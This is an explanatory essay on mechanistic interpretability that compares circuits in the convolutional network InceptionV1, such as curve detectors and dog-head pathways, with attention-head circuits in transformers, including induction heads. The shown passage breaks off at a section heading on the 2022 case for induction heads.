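# Do transformer attention heads form circuits like those found in convolutional networks?

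## Circuits, convolution and attention

A circuit in an artificial neural network is a small part of the trained network that carries out a computation a person can describe. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain how the numbers inside a network produce its outputs. It took its present shape in research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and found that they could read some of those connections as short algorithms.

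The most widely used assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on a different design, the transformer. Its distinctive part is the attention head, which moves information from one position in the input to another and computes which positions to draw on for each input. Researchers have since described many "circuits" made of attention heads. Whether these are the same kind of thing as the circuits in InceptionV1 depends partly on how heads behave and partly on the definition of "circuit", which has broadened.

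### Features, and three uses of one word

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each with a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in the space of these activations, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and often just a single neuron. A feature is meaningful if it responds to some property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curved edge or a floppy ear.

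A circuit in their sense is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the trained weights between features in neighbouring layers. If two features are the directions n₁ and n₂, and W is the weight matrix between their layers, the edge has strength n₁Wn₂ᵀ. This is a single number, or a small grid of numbers in a convolutional layer, and anyone with the model can calculate it. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features.

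Research on transformers uses "circuit" in two further ways. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named two matrices inside a single attention head the "QK circuit", which governs where the head attends, and the "OV circuit", which governs what it copies. Other researchers use the word for a set of heads found by experiment. They switch off parts of a model, or swap their activations, and keep the parts that a behaviour needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines circuits broadly enough to include these sets. Its nodes may be features or whole components, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. The survey also separates circuits for a task, which researchers check on a whole set of prompts, from circuits that account for the output on one prompt.

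The difference between these uses matters for the comparison because an edge in InceptionV1 is a weight, while an edge in a circuit found by experiment may be only a measured effect, where disturbing one head changes another head's output. Such a circuit can be real even if nobody yet knows what passes along its edges.

### The same weights at every place

A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across the whole input. In one dimension, with a grid of three weights, the output at place i is

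yᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁

Suppose training produces the weights −1, 0 and 1, and the input is a row of five brightness values: 0, 0, 5, 5, 5. The outputs at the second, third and fourth places are 5, 5 and 0, so the layer responds where dark changes to bright. If the edge is reversed, giving the input 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, −5 and −5. The weight from the third input to the second output is still +1, as it is for every row the trained network processes. The weight from the fourth input to the third output is also +1, because the layer applies the same three weights at every position.

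For images, the grid of weights is two-dimensional, and each pair of features in an earlier and a later layer has its own grid. Many of these grids in InceptionV1 are five by five, so the connection between two features consists of 25 numbers, which a researcher can display as a small picture. After summing the weighted inputs, the network sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). This can make a neuron's output zero for a particular photograph, but it doesn't change the weights.

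This arrangement limits how far apart two values can be and still be compared. The chapter *Transformers*, from an MIT textbook on computer vision, describes a network with two convolutional layers, each using a grid three places wide. The network cannot compare the first value in a row with the seventh because none of its neurons is connected to both. More layers or bigger grids would fix that, but would require more computation and training data.

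### Connections recomputed for every input

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in an image. Each token's position then carries a vector, a list of numbers, written x below. An attention head multiplies these vectors by trained matrices. The reading position i supplies a query, W_Q xᵢ, and each position j that the head may read from supplies a key, W_K xⱼ, and a value, W_V xⱼ. The match between query and key is their dot product, and multiplying the two matrices together in advance gives a compact form of it:

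score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A function called softmax then turns the scores for one reading position into weights that are positive and sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

aᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to mix what it copies, and an output matrix W_O puts the result into a form that later layers can use:

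output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

(Working models also divide each score by the square root of the query's length, which keeps the scores in a manageable range.)

A toy example shows how attention differs from convolution. Let each vector have two numbers, the first being 1 for a pronoun and the second being 1 for a name. Suppose W_QK makes the score twice the reader's first number times the second number of the position being read, so that pronouns attend to names. In "Anna says she", the vectors are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). With "she" as the reader, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. In "Ask Anna, she" (ignoring the comma), the scores are 0, 2 and 0, and the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The connection from the first position to the third has fallen from 0.79 to 0.11, although no trained number has changed.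 In "Anna says so", the reader is neither a pronoun nor a name, so every score is zero and each position gets a weight of one third.

If W_OV copies only the second number, the head adds (0, 0.79) at the position of "she" in both of the first two sentences. The same rule has copied the name from a different position in each sentence. Training therefore fixes a head's rule for making connections, and the connections themselves exist only while the model processes a particular text.

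Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads can be cleanly separated from what it moves. One can run a model, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen, which makes the attention layers linear, much like a network with fixed weights. Each input therefore has a fixed graph to inspect, as in InceptionV1, but the graph changes from one input to the next.

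The two designs otherwise have much in common. As *Transformers* shows, the query, key and value steps are convolutions with a grid one place wide, since they apply one matrix at every position. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) compares the heads in an attention layer to the channels of a convolutional layer. A head can also learn to read from a fixed distance away, such as from the previous token, and attention layers can provably imitate convolution. The designs differ in the mixing step, because attention lets every position interact with every other position that the model allows it to read.

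The two matrices are very readable in a model with a single attention layer and little else. Elhage and colleagues multiplied W_QK and W_OV by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. This produced tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which show which earlier word a given word attends to and which next words become likelier as a result. The tables also exposed a mistake the model makes. A head that raises the chance of "keep … in mind" and of "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate matrices determine where the head attends and what it predicts. Each entry in a table has a plain meaning, but with about 50,000 tokens one table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

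### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Heads do not pass their results directly to one another. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one transformer layer turns the vectors h into new ones in two moves:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in the layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of neurons, W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. It acts on each position separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position, and attention layers as moving and processing it between positions.

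Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, however distant. Elhage and colleagues describe such layers as connected by "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. A head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or even tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of it and never interact.

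Researchers call the interaction between attention heads composition. A later head may use an earlier head's output to form its queries or keys, which changes where it attends, or to form its values, which changes what it copies. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, rely on composition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah set out a convenient shorthand for composition in terms of features. If X is a feature for some property of a token, a head that copies from the previous token turns X into prev(X), "the token before this one was X". A head that repeats what it reads turns X into say(X), a feature that pushes the model to output X. In this shorthand, an OV circuit is again a list of connections between features, which is quite close to the 2020 work's idea of a circuit.

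### Intervening on a model

Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution to see what changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes setting the component's output to zero, replacing it with an average over many inputs, and replacing it with the output from one other input. The choice matters because the rest of the model may never receive a zero from that component in normal use, and if so, the damage is weak evidence of what the component does.

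In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, takes one component's activation from the first run and inserts it into the second. If the second run's prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", for example, that activation carried information that determines which country the model predicts. Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components, leaving the other connections unchanged.

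A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while the rest of the model uses activations from a different input. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches the full model's behaviour under that substitution. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient all at the same time.

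### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. They explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can store a feature along each of these as long as few are active together. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have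 its own.

Researchers usually separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation vector h as a sum of directions from a long learned list. In the formula h ≈ Dz, D holds the directions and z gives the strength of each. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing h and the total size of the entries in z, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. The few active directions often have a clear meaning where single neurons have none. But they only approximate the model, and finding directions with clear meanings does not prove that the model used superposition.

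### Relational, contextual and global abstraction

People often credit attention with handling something "more abstract" than convolution does. That covers at least three abilities, and they can come apart.

Relational abstraction means responding to the relations between items, regardless of what the items are. In "Red, blue, red; cat, dog, cat", the third word of each group repeats the first, and a model that has learned this relation can continue the pattern with new words. The query-key score seems well suited to this because it compares two positions. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that some early heads copy only an item's position and discard its identity. Even so, *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory* (2024) cites several studies in which transformers were slow to learn relational tasks.

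Contextual abstraction means interpreting the same item differently depending on its context. In "The river had flooded, so we kept away from the bank", "bank" means the land beside the river rather than a lender, and interpreting it correctly requires information from the word "river".

Global abstraction means using information from distant parts of the input, or from the input as a whole. In "The keys that the caretaker left beside the old boiler on the first night of the storm were rusty", the verb is "were" because its subject is "keys", sixteen words earlier.

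Convolutional networks can also encode relations and combine information from distant positions, to some extent. A car detector that requires windows above wheels encodes a spatial relation, which training has fixed in the filter's weights. Each further layer takes in a wider area of the image. These abilities are therefore not unique to attention. Evidence is needed to show whether particular attention heads carry such information through a mechanism that people can interpret.

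### Five tests for a circuit

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and said that none was specific to curves. They also claimed that similar circuits form in different networks. The arguments and this claim yield five tests that can also be applied to attention heads.

1. **Meaning on ordinary data.** The part responds to one describable thing across real inputs. For curves, this rested on the photographs that made each neuron fire, backed up by artificial curves, rotated images and images optimised to excite the neuron.
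2. **Readable weights.** One can see in the trained weights how the part does its job, as they could with the weights that build a curve detector from earlier features.
3. **Confirmed interventions.** Changing the part has the effect that the explanation predicts. They set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.
4. **Fitting use downstream.** Later parts use the output in a way that makes sense, as circle and spiral detectors use curves.
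5. **Recurrence in other models.** The same structure forms again in networks that somebody else trained, or that started from different random numbers.

The tests provide little information about how much of a behaviour a circuit leaves out. Barez and colleagues include completeness among their five dimensions for judging interpretability research, and the curve circuits would fall short on it because they have a long tail of small weights that no one has explained.

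Attention makes the second test much harder. A weight in a convolution links one earlier feature to one later feature at a set distance, while a head's connection involves a feature at the reading position, another at the position it reads from, and whatever the head then copies. Softmax also makes the weight on one position depend on the scores of all the others, so a strong match can get little weight if another match is stronger. The residual stream has no natural axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Its individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, and features have to be found another way, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. Still, with the key held fixed, the attention score is linear in the query, so it splits into a sum of contributions from separate features. *Decomposing Query-Key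 Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses this to find the features behind attention scores in two mid-sized language models.

The first test is also easier to misjudge for attention heads. A neuron gives one number at each position, which is easy to rank and inspect, while a head gives a number for every pair of positions as well as a vector. A high attention weight can also have little effect if the vector the head copies is small, which is one reason Ferrando and colleagues warn against treating attention weights as explanations.

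Interventions on attention heads are simple to carry out, because each head's output is a separate term in a sum and can be subtracted, but the results are hard to interpret. Later components sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair, which can make an important head look unimportant. Removing a head can also alter the attention patterns of heads in later layers, so the experiment changes the graph it was meant to measure. Downstream use is also harder to trace for heads than for curve detectors. The components that use a curve detector's output are mainly in the next layer, whereas any later head or MLP layer may read what a head wrote, and a later head may read it through its queries, keys or values.

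Recurrence across models is hard to establish for either design. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal, as they had found only a couple of low-level features in several image networks. A strict test would require finding the same features, connected by the same weights, in several models. In 2026, Barez and colleagues found decent support for the idea that different models learn similar algorithms, but much weaker support for the idea that they represent those algorithms internally in the same way.

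## Circuits in the convolutional network InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, has about 10,000 neurons. Its makers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, many of them breeds of dog. The only training signal was the correct category, so the neurons that detect curves, fur or wheels formed without anyone specifying them. Because the network applies the same weights at every position in an image, each neuron produces a grid of outputs.

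The best-studied neurons in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in the early layer mixed3b. Each responds to a curved line or boundary that has a radius of about 60 pixels and faces a particular direction. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for this description, four about what makes the neurons fire and three about the weights that connect them to other neurons.

### What makes a curve detector fire

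Feature visualisation generates an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. A program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation a(x), moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

where x is the image and η is the size of the step. *Feature Visualization* (2017) included such images for every channel of GoogLeNet. For the curve detectors, the procedure reliably produces curves, even when researchers add a term that rewards variety among the images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence about causes, whereas photographs that happen to excite a neuron show only a correlation.

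An image that produces an extreme activation may be unrepresentative, because a neuron could respond to curves at its peak and to something else at moderate levels. The team therefore studied a single curve detector across its whole activation range. One researcher labelled more than 800 ImageNet images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated the neuron most contained curves facing the expected way. Weaker activations corresponded to curves that were too flat, tilted or broken, and the most negative ones to curves more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation. Some images that activated the neuron seemed to contain no curve, but tracing the activation back to neurons in the previous layer often revealed a faint one.

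This neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of its activation, weighted by strength. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. That is plausible given the faint curves, but the percentage alone cannot rule out a secondary function.

For more control, the researchers drew curves of different orientations and radii, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect, and colour and brightness mattered little. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

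The fourth argument comes from rotating photographs. When an image that activates one curve detector is rotated, that detector gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts. Olah and colleagues wrote that the family covers all 360 degrees, but plots of the ten neurons had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team explained the gaps partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different directions.

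### Reading the algorithm in the weights

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. The first layer contains Gabor filters, each of which responds to edges at a particular angle. The next layers combine these into detectors for lines and tiny curves, and the layer before mixed3b has early curve detectors that are less selective than the final ones.

The connection from one early detector e to one full detector c is a five-by-five grid of weights. Its contribution to the full detector at place p is

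Σ_d w_ec(d) · a_e(p + d)

where a_e is the early detector's activation and d runs over the 25 positions in the grid. When both detectors face the same way, the large positive weights themselves form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. A made-up grid for two detectors of arches, the top part of a circle, might look like this:

```
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0   0   0   2
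 2  -1  -1  -1   2
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose the image contains an arch, and the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the seven places along it. The contributions add up to 15. A straight line along the top row might produce an activation of only 0.3 at each of five places, for a total of 2.1. The full detector therefore fires when short curved segments line up along a longer curve.

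Early detectors that face the opposite way have negative weights all along the curve, so they suppress the full detector. If an early detector faces nearly the same way, its weights are often larger on the side of the curve it matches better.

The weights also rotate with the detectors. Let w_α,β(d) be the weight at position d between an early detector facing angle α and a full detector facing angle β, and let R_φ stand for a rotation by φ. Then, approximately,

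w_α+φ,β+φ(R_φ d) ≈ w_α,β(d)

If both detectors rotate by the same angle, the grid of weights between them rotates too. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. Convolution guarantees a similar regularity when a pattern shifts sideways, but InceptionV1 had to learn the rotational symmetry in training. This symmetry makes the circuit much easier to explain, since an account of one curve detector mostly covers the other nine.

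These grids are simplified. In this part of InceptionV1, a one-by-one layer first compresses the features into fewer channels, and the five-by-five layer then takes the result as input. The researchers multiplied the two layers' weights together and ignored the ReLU between them. They also set aside the many small, unexplained weights.

The sixth argument is that, in later layers, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors, with weights that combine the curves as one would expect for each shape.

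For the seventh argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built a curve-detecting network by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for a 2020 computer vision conference, described it as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. On drawn curves, the handmade detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, though they handled colours and textures less well. According to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, putting the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 mostly recovered the original performance. Nanda lists as an open problem how much performance a better version could recover, such as one that handles colour.

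A handmade circuit proves that an algorithm can perform the task, but not that the trained network uses it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), for example, a language model wrote the weights of a digit classifier that was about 49 per cent accurate, but this doesn't show how a trained classifier recognises digits. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the handmade algorithm to detect curves is stronger because the handmade weights follow a structure that researchers had already found in the network.

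### A feature nobody had predicted

Curve detectors are easy to predict in a vision model, so researchers who look for them could be seeing what they expect. High-low frequency detectors are a useful check on this because the team had not anticipated them and was at first confused by them. Each one responds where a fine, busy pattern lies on one side and a smooth area on the other. They make sense as a cue for the edge of an object, especially against a blurred background.

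High-low frequency detectors, like curve detectors, come in a family, with one neuron for each of several orientations. In the next layer, boundary detectors combine their outputs with other cues, such as changes in colour, and respond largely regardless of which side has the high-frequency pattern. Olah and colleagues reported that all seven of their arguments about curve detectors also apply to these neurons with some adjustment, such as testing them with artificial textures instead of artificial curves.

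### Dog heads facing left and right

A third, more abstract circuit spans four layers. Across three of them, InceptionV1 maintains two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end of the circuit take positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

A stripped-down version shows the effect of the inhibition. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right:

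left = ReLU(L − R), right = ReLU(R − L), head = left + right

If exactly one of L and R is 1, the final output is 1. If both are 1, the pathways cancel and the output is 0. The circuit in InceptionV1 behaves somewhat like this, although parts of heads also influence the final neurons by more direct routes.

The spatial weights are evidence that the network responds to how eyes, fur and a snout are arranged, not just to their presence. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. The final neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads over areas that extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snouts can converge on the same point.

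This circuit therefore encodes the position of a head relative to a neck, then discards a difference that does not matter for identifying the animal. A network can learn these steps for dog heads without learning a general rule for whether one thing is to the left of another.

When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, they had not yet tested the circuit by editing its weights. Olah reported one such test in the conference talk. Removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the explanation predicts. General damage to the network would have affected animals facing either direction.

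### Cars stored in dog neurons

The car detector that requires windows above wheels is a neuron in mixed4c, one layer later. The next layer has no dedicated car detector, and the network instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem to detect mainly dogs.

This is a clear example of superposition. The network had a separate car signal and then mixed it with others, so the mixing isn't the result of a failure to separate them. Olah and colleagues believe that this arrangement saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. The weights show the mixing directly, but the explanation for why training produced it is more speculative.

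The polysemantic neuron 4e:55, which fires for both cats and cars, is in a nearby layer. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. The clear account of curve detectors depended on choosing neurons that respond mostly to one feature.

### Evidence from other networks

The team found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with quite different designs: InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also found both in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks it trained from scratch. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that curve detectors exist in "sort of" every vision model his team had examined.

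This is decent evidence that the features recur, at least in early layers. It is much weaker evidence that the circuits do, because Olah and colleagues had not compared the weights. They also pointed out that two different features, such as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, could be highly correlated across photographs. They therefore called their evidence "anecdotal", and they did not know whether low-level features were unusual in recurring.

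### How far to trust feature visualisation

Some researchers doubted from the start that such neurons had the meanings people gave them. They argued that image networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. Feature visualisation can help settle such disputes. Olah's talk gives the example of a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs' heads. The photographs alone don't show whether the neuron detects heads, snouts or the fur found on heads. The generated image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged as they would be on a head, which suggests that the neuron detects heads.

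But a person still has to interpret the image, which may show something that could not exist. The image for the neuron that detects dog heads from any angle, for example, has an impossible geometry. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b looked like a curve detector with some odd secondary behaviour, but photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The image also shows only what activates a neuron most, so it may miss weaker responses to other things.

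Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, accounted for these problems by sampling photographs from ten equal bands of activation, from zero to the maximum, and using feature visualisation alongside them. Gorton also found that a popular software library's copy of InceptionV1 had small differences in a step that rescales activations, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Results from that copy would therefore not have described quite the same network as the original work.

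### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

Gorton revisited InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which did not yet exist in their current form in 2020. Gorton trained them on activations from the same five early layers that Olah's team had catalogued, giving each autoencoder two to eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

Some neurons that had been hard to explain turned out to contribute to several clear features. The autoencoder split one neuron in the second layer, which the original team could not categorise, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts, and edges. Another neuron, in mixed3b, had seemed to respond most to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a detector for any boundary and a detector for furry ones.

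The new features also filled several gaps in the curve family. Gorton repeated the earlier test with drawn curves and found some features that closely matched the known neurons and others that responded to directions for which no neuron existed. So the network also represents curves in those directions, but it uses combinations of neurons, which a search of single neurons would miss.

Gorton also examined a double-curve neuron. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher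 chooses.

Gorton presented these results as examples and did not systematically test how common they are. InceptionV1 also divides some layers into branches with grids of different sizes, and for mixed3b Gorton at first used only the five-by-five branch, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. The features already found were still valid, but the first analysis had missed others.

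Barez and colleagues list problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers train the autoencoder from a different random starting point. Curves may be especially difficult because their orientation varies continuously around a circle, and an autoencoder has to cover that circle with separate directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that such directions give only partial views of a curved structure, whose meaning becomes clear when the directions are considered together. If this applies to InceptionV1, there may be no correct number of curve detectors, and the whole family would be a better unit of explanation than any one detector.

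Gorton's three main claims are all about features. To extend the curve circuit, someone would also have to calculate the weights between the new features and check that those weights form the same rotating pattern, as the 2020 analysis did for neurons.

### Finding circuits automatically

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a method for extracting circuits from convolutional networks without studying each neuron by hand. The method traces how features in different layers depend on one another. Intervening on the circuits it finds changes the model's output, and editing them can defend a model against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake.

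*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measures how small such circuits can be. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories, an algorithm scored every connection by its contribution to that category and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The median circuit needed only 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned network's accuracy, as the study measured it. Even 5 per cent of AlexNet's connections is far too many for a person to read. Like the experiments that find sets of attention heads, the method locates a computation without explaining how it works.

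Most of the field has meanwhile moved to language models, as Nanda noted, and much of the original programme on image networks remains unfinished.

### How much of InceptionV1 anyone has explained

In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 per cent of the 1,056 neurons in early vision (the first five layers). The depth of that understanding varied widely. The team spent months on the ten curve detectors, which it had expected to take a week, but only a few minutes on many other neurons. It also regarded some of its groupings of neurons as categories of convenience.

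Those figures are counts of neurons, and knowing what a neuron responds to is easier than knowing how the network computes it. The handmade curve circuit replaced about 50,000 parameters in a network with several million. Olah said in the same talk that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network, and suggested InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try.

The work on curves did not include the faithfulness scores that later became common for transformers. Nanda lists as open problems whether activation patching works on InceptionV1 at all, and what causal scrubbing would show about the curve circuit. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the behaviour persists. The curve circuit sets a high standard for explaining a small part of a network from its weights, but it never accounted for most of InceptionV1, and attention circuits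 don't need to account for most of a transformer to count as the same kind of thing.

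## Induction heads

The best-understood attention circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the circuit makes "Potter" more likely as the next token. It follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. It usually needs a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one.

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. These heads are the best candidate for a transformer equivalent of curve detectors because their function is simple to describe, they form in models of very different sizes, and researchers can read their mechanism from the weights in small models.

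### Tracing a repeated name

Take the text "Harry Potter waved. Harry", ignoring the full stop. The model has to predict what follows the second "Harry".

The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies that earlier token's identity into the residual stream, in different dimensions from those that hold the current token. At "Potter", the stream then contains both "this token is Potter" and "the token before this one was Harry".

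The induction head forms its query from the current token, "Harry", and its keys from the dimensions that the previous-token head wrote to. Suppose a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score for the query "Harry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harry | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | Potter | the token before was Harry | 4 |
| 3 | waved | the token before was Potter | 0 |
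| 4 | Harry | the token before was waved | 0 |

Softmax turns these scores into a weight of about 0.95 on position 2. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at that position, "Potter", which raises its probability as the next token.

An induction head matches on one token and copies the next, which is why a standard model needs two layers to form one. Without the previous-token head, the key at "Potter" would contain nothing about "Harry". The best match for "Harry" would be another "Harry", and the induction head would copy that instead of "Potter". If the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

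This is composition through the keys, or K-composition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported evidence of a second mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "Harry" to the first and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and uses the result in its query. This works only in models that add positional information to the residual stream.

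### Matching and copying in the weights

Elhage and colleagues extended their token-by-token tables from one-layer models to induction heads. With W_E for the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U for the one that turns vectors into predictions, the two products that matter are

matching: M = W_Eᵀ · W_QK(induction) · W_OV(previous) · W_E

copying: C = W_U · W_OV(induction) · W_E

The entry of M in row a and column b is how much a reader at token a adds to its score for any position preceded by token b. The corresponding entry of C is how much attending to token b raises the prediction of token a. An ideal induction head would have large positive values along the diagonal of both tables and small values elsewhere.

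Since the tables have billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table C is a weighted combination of tokens, v, that C only rescales, so Cv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination makes the same combination more likely. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) copies both tokens and has eigenvalues 2 and 2. If the rows are (0, 2) and (2, 0), attending to either token makes the other more likely, and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

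Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for both M and C. This result isn't circular, even though the team first noticed these heads through their strong K-composition. Strong composition only makes M large, which is no reason to expect the eigenvalues of M or C to be positive.

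Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the test has limits. A matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to its second token makes that token less likely. Copying is also common among heads that don't perform induction, such as 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model, so the matching product, rather than copying, distinguishes induction heads.

After publication, the team found a software bug in its diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small model was more complicated than the two-head account.

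Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, got a clearer result by training a smaller model, with two layers of one head each and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model had to read pairs of items and labels, then give the label of a repeated item. The researchers rewrote its weights as tables in terms of tokens and positions, and found that a single line of large numbers dominated each layer. In the first layer, the line links each position to the one before it. In the second, it links the current token to whatever the first head retrieved. Apart from some noise, these tables completely describe the model.

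The diagonals simplify the explanation much as rotational symmetry does for the curve detectors. The explanation of how an ideal induction head handles "Harry" also applies to every other token in the vocabulary.

### The same circuit in terms of features

In a 2025 restatement for Anthropic, Olah explains why the eigenvalues are positive, using the features X, prev(X) and say(X). The induction head's QK circuit pairs X at the reading position with prev(X) at the position being read, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X). With the features listed in matching order along the rows and columns, each circuit is roughly a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which has positive eigenvalues.

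In small models, the token vectors can stand in for the simplest features, so the products M and C were good enough. Olah's version also covers longer matches, in which the QK circuit pairs prev(Y) at the attending position with "Y was two tokens back" at the position attended to. X does not have to be a token, and researchers have traced induction on rhymes and meanings in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The restatement is a conceptual sketch that Anthropic offered as informal notes, with no new measurements.

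### The 2022 case for induction heads

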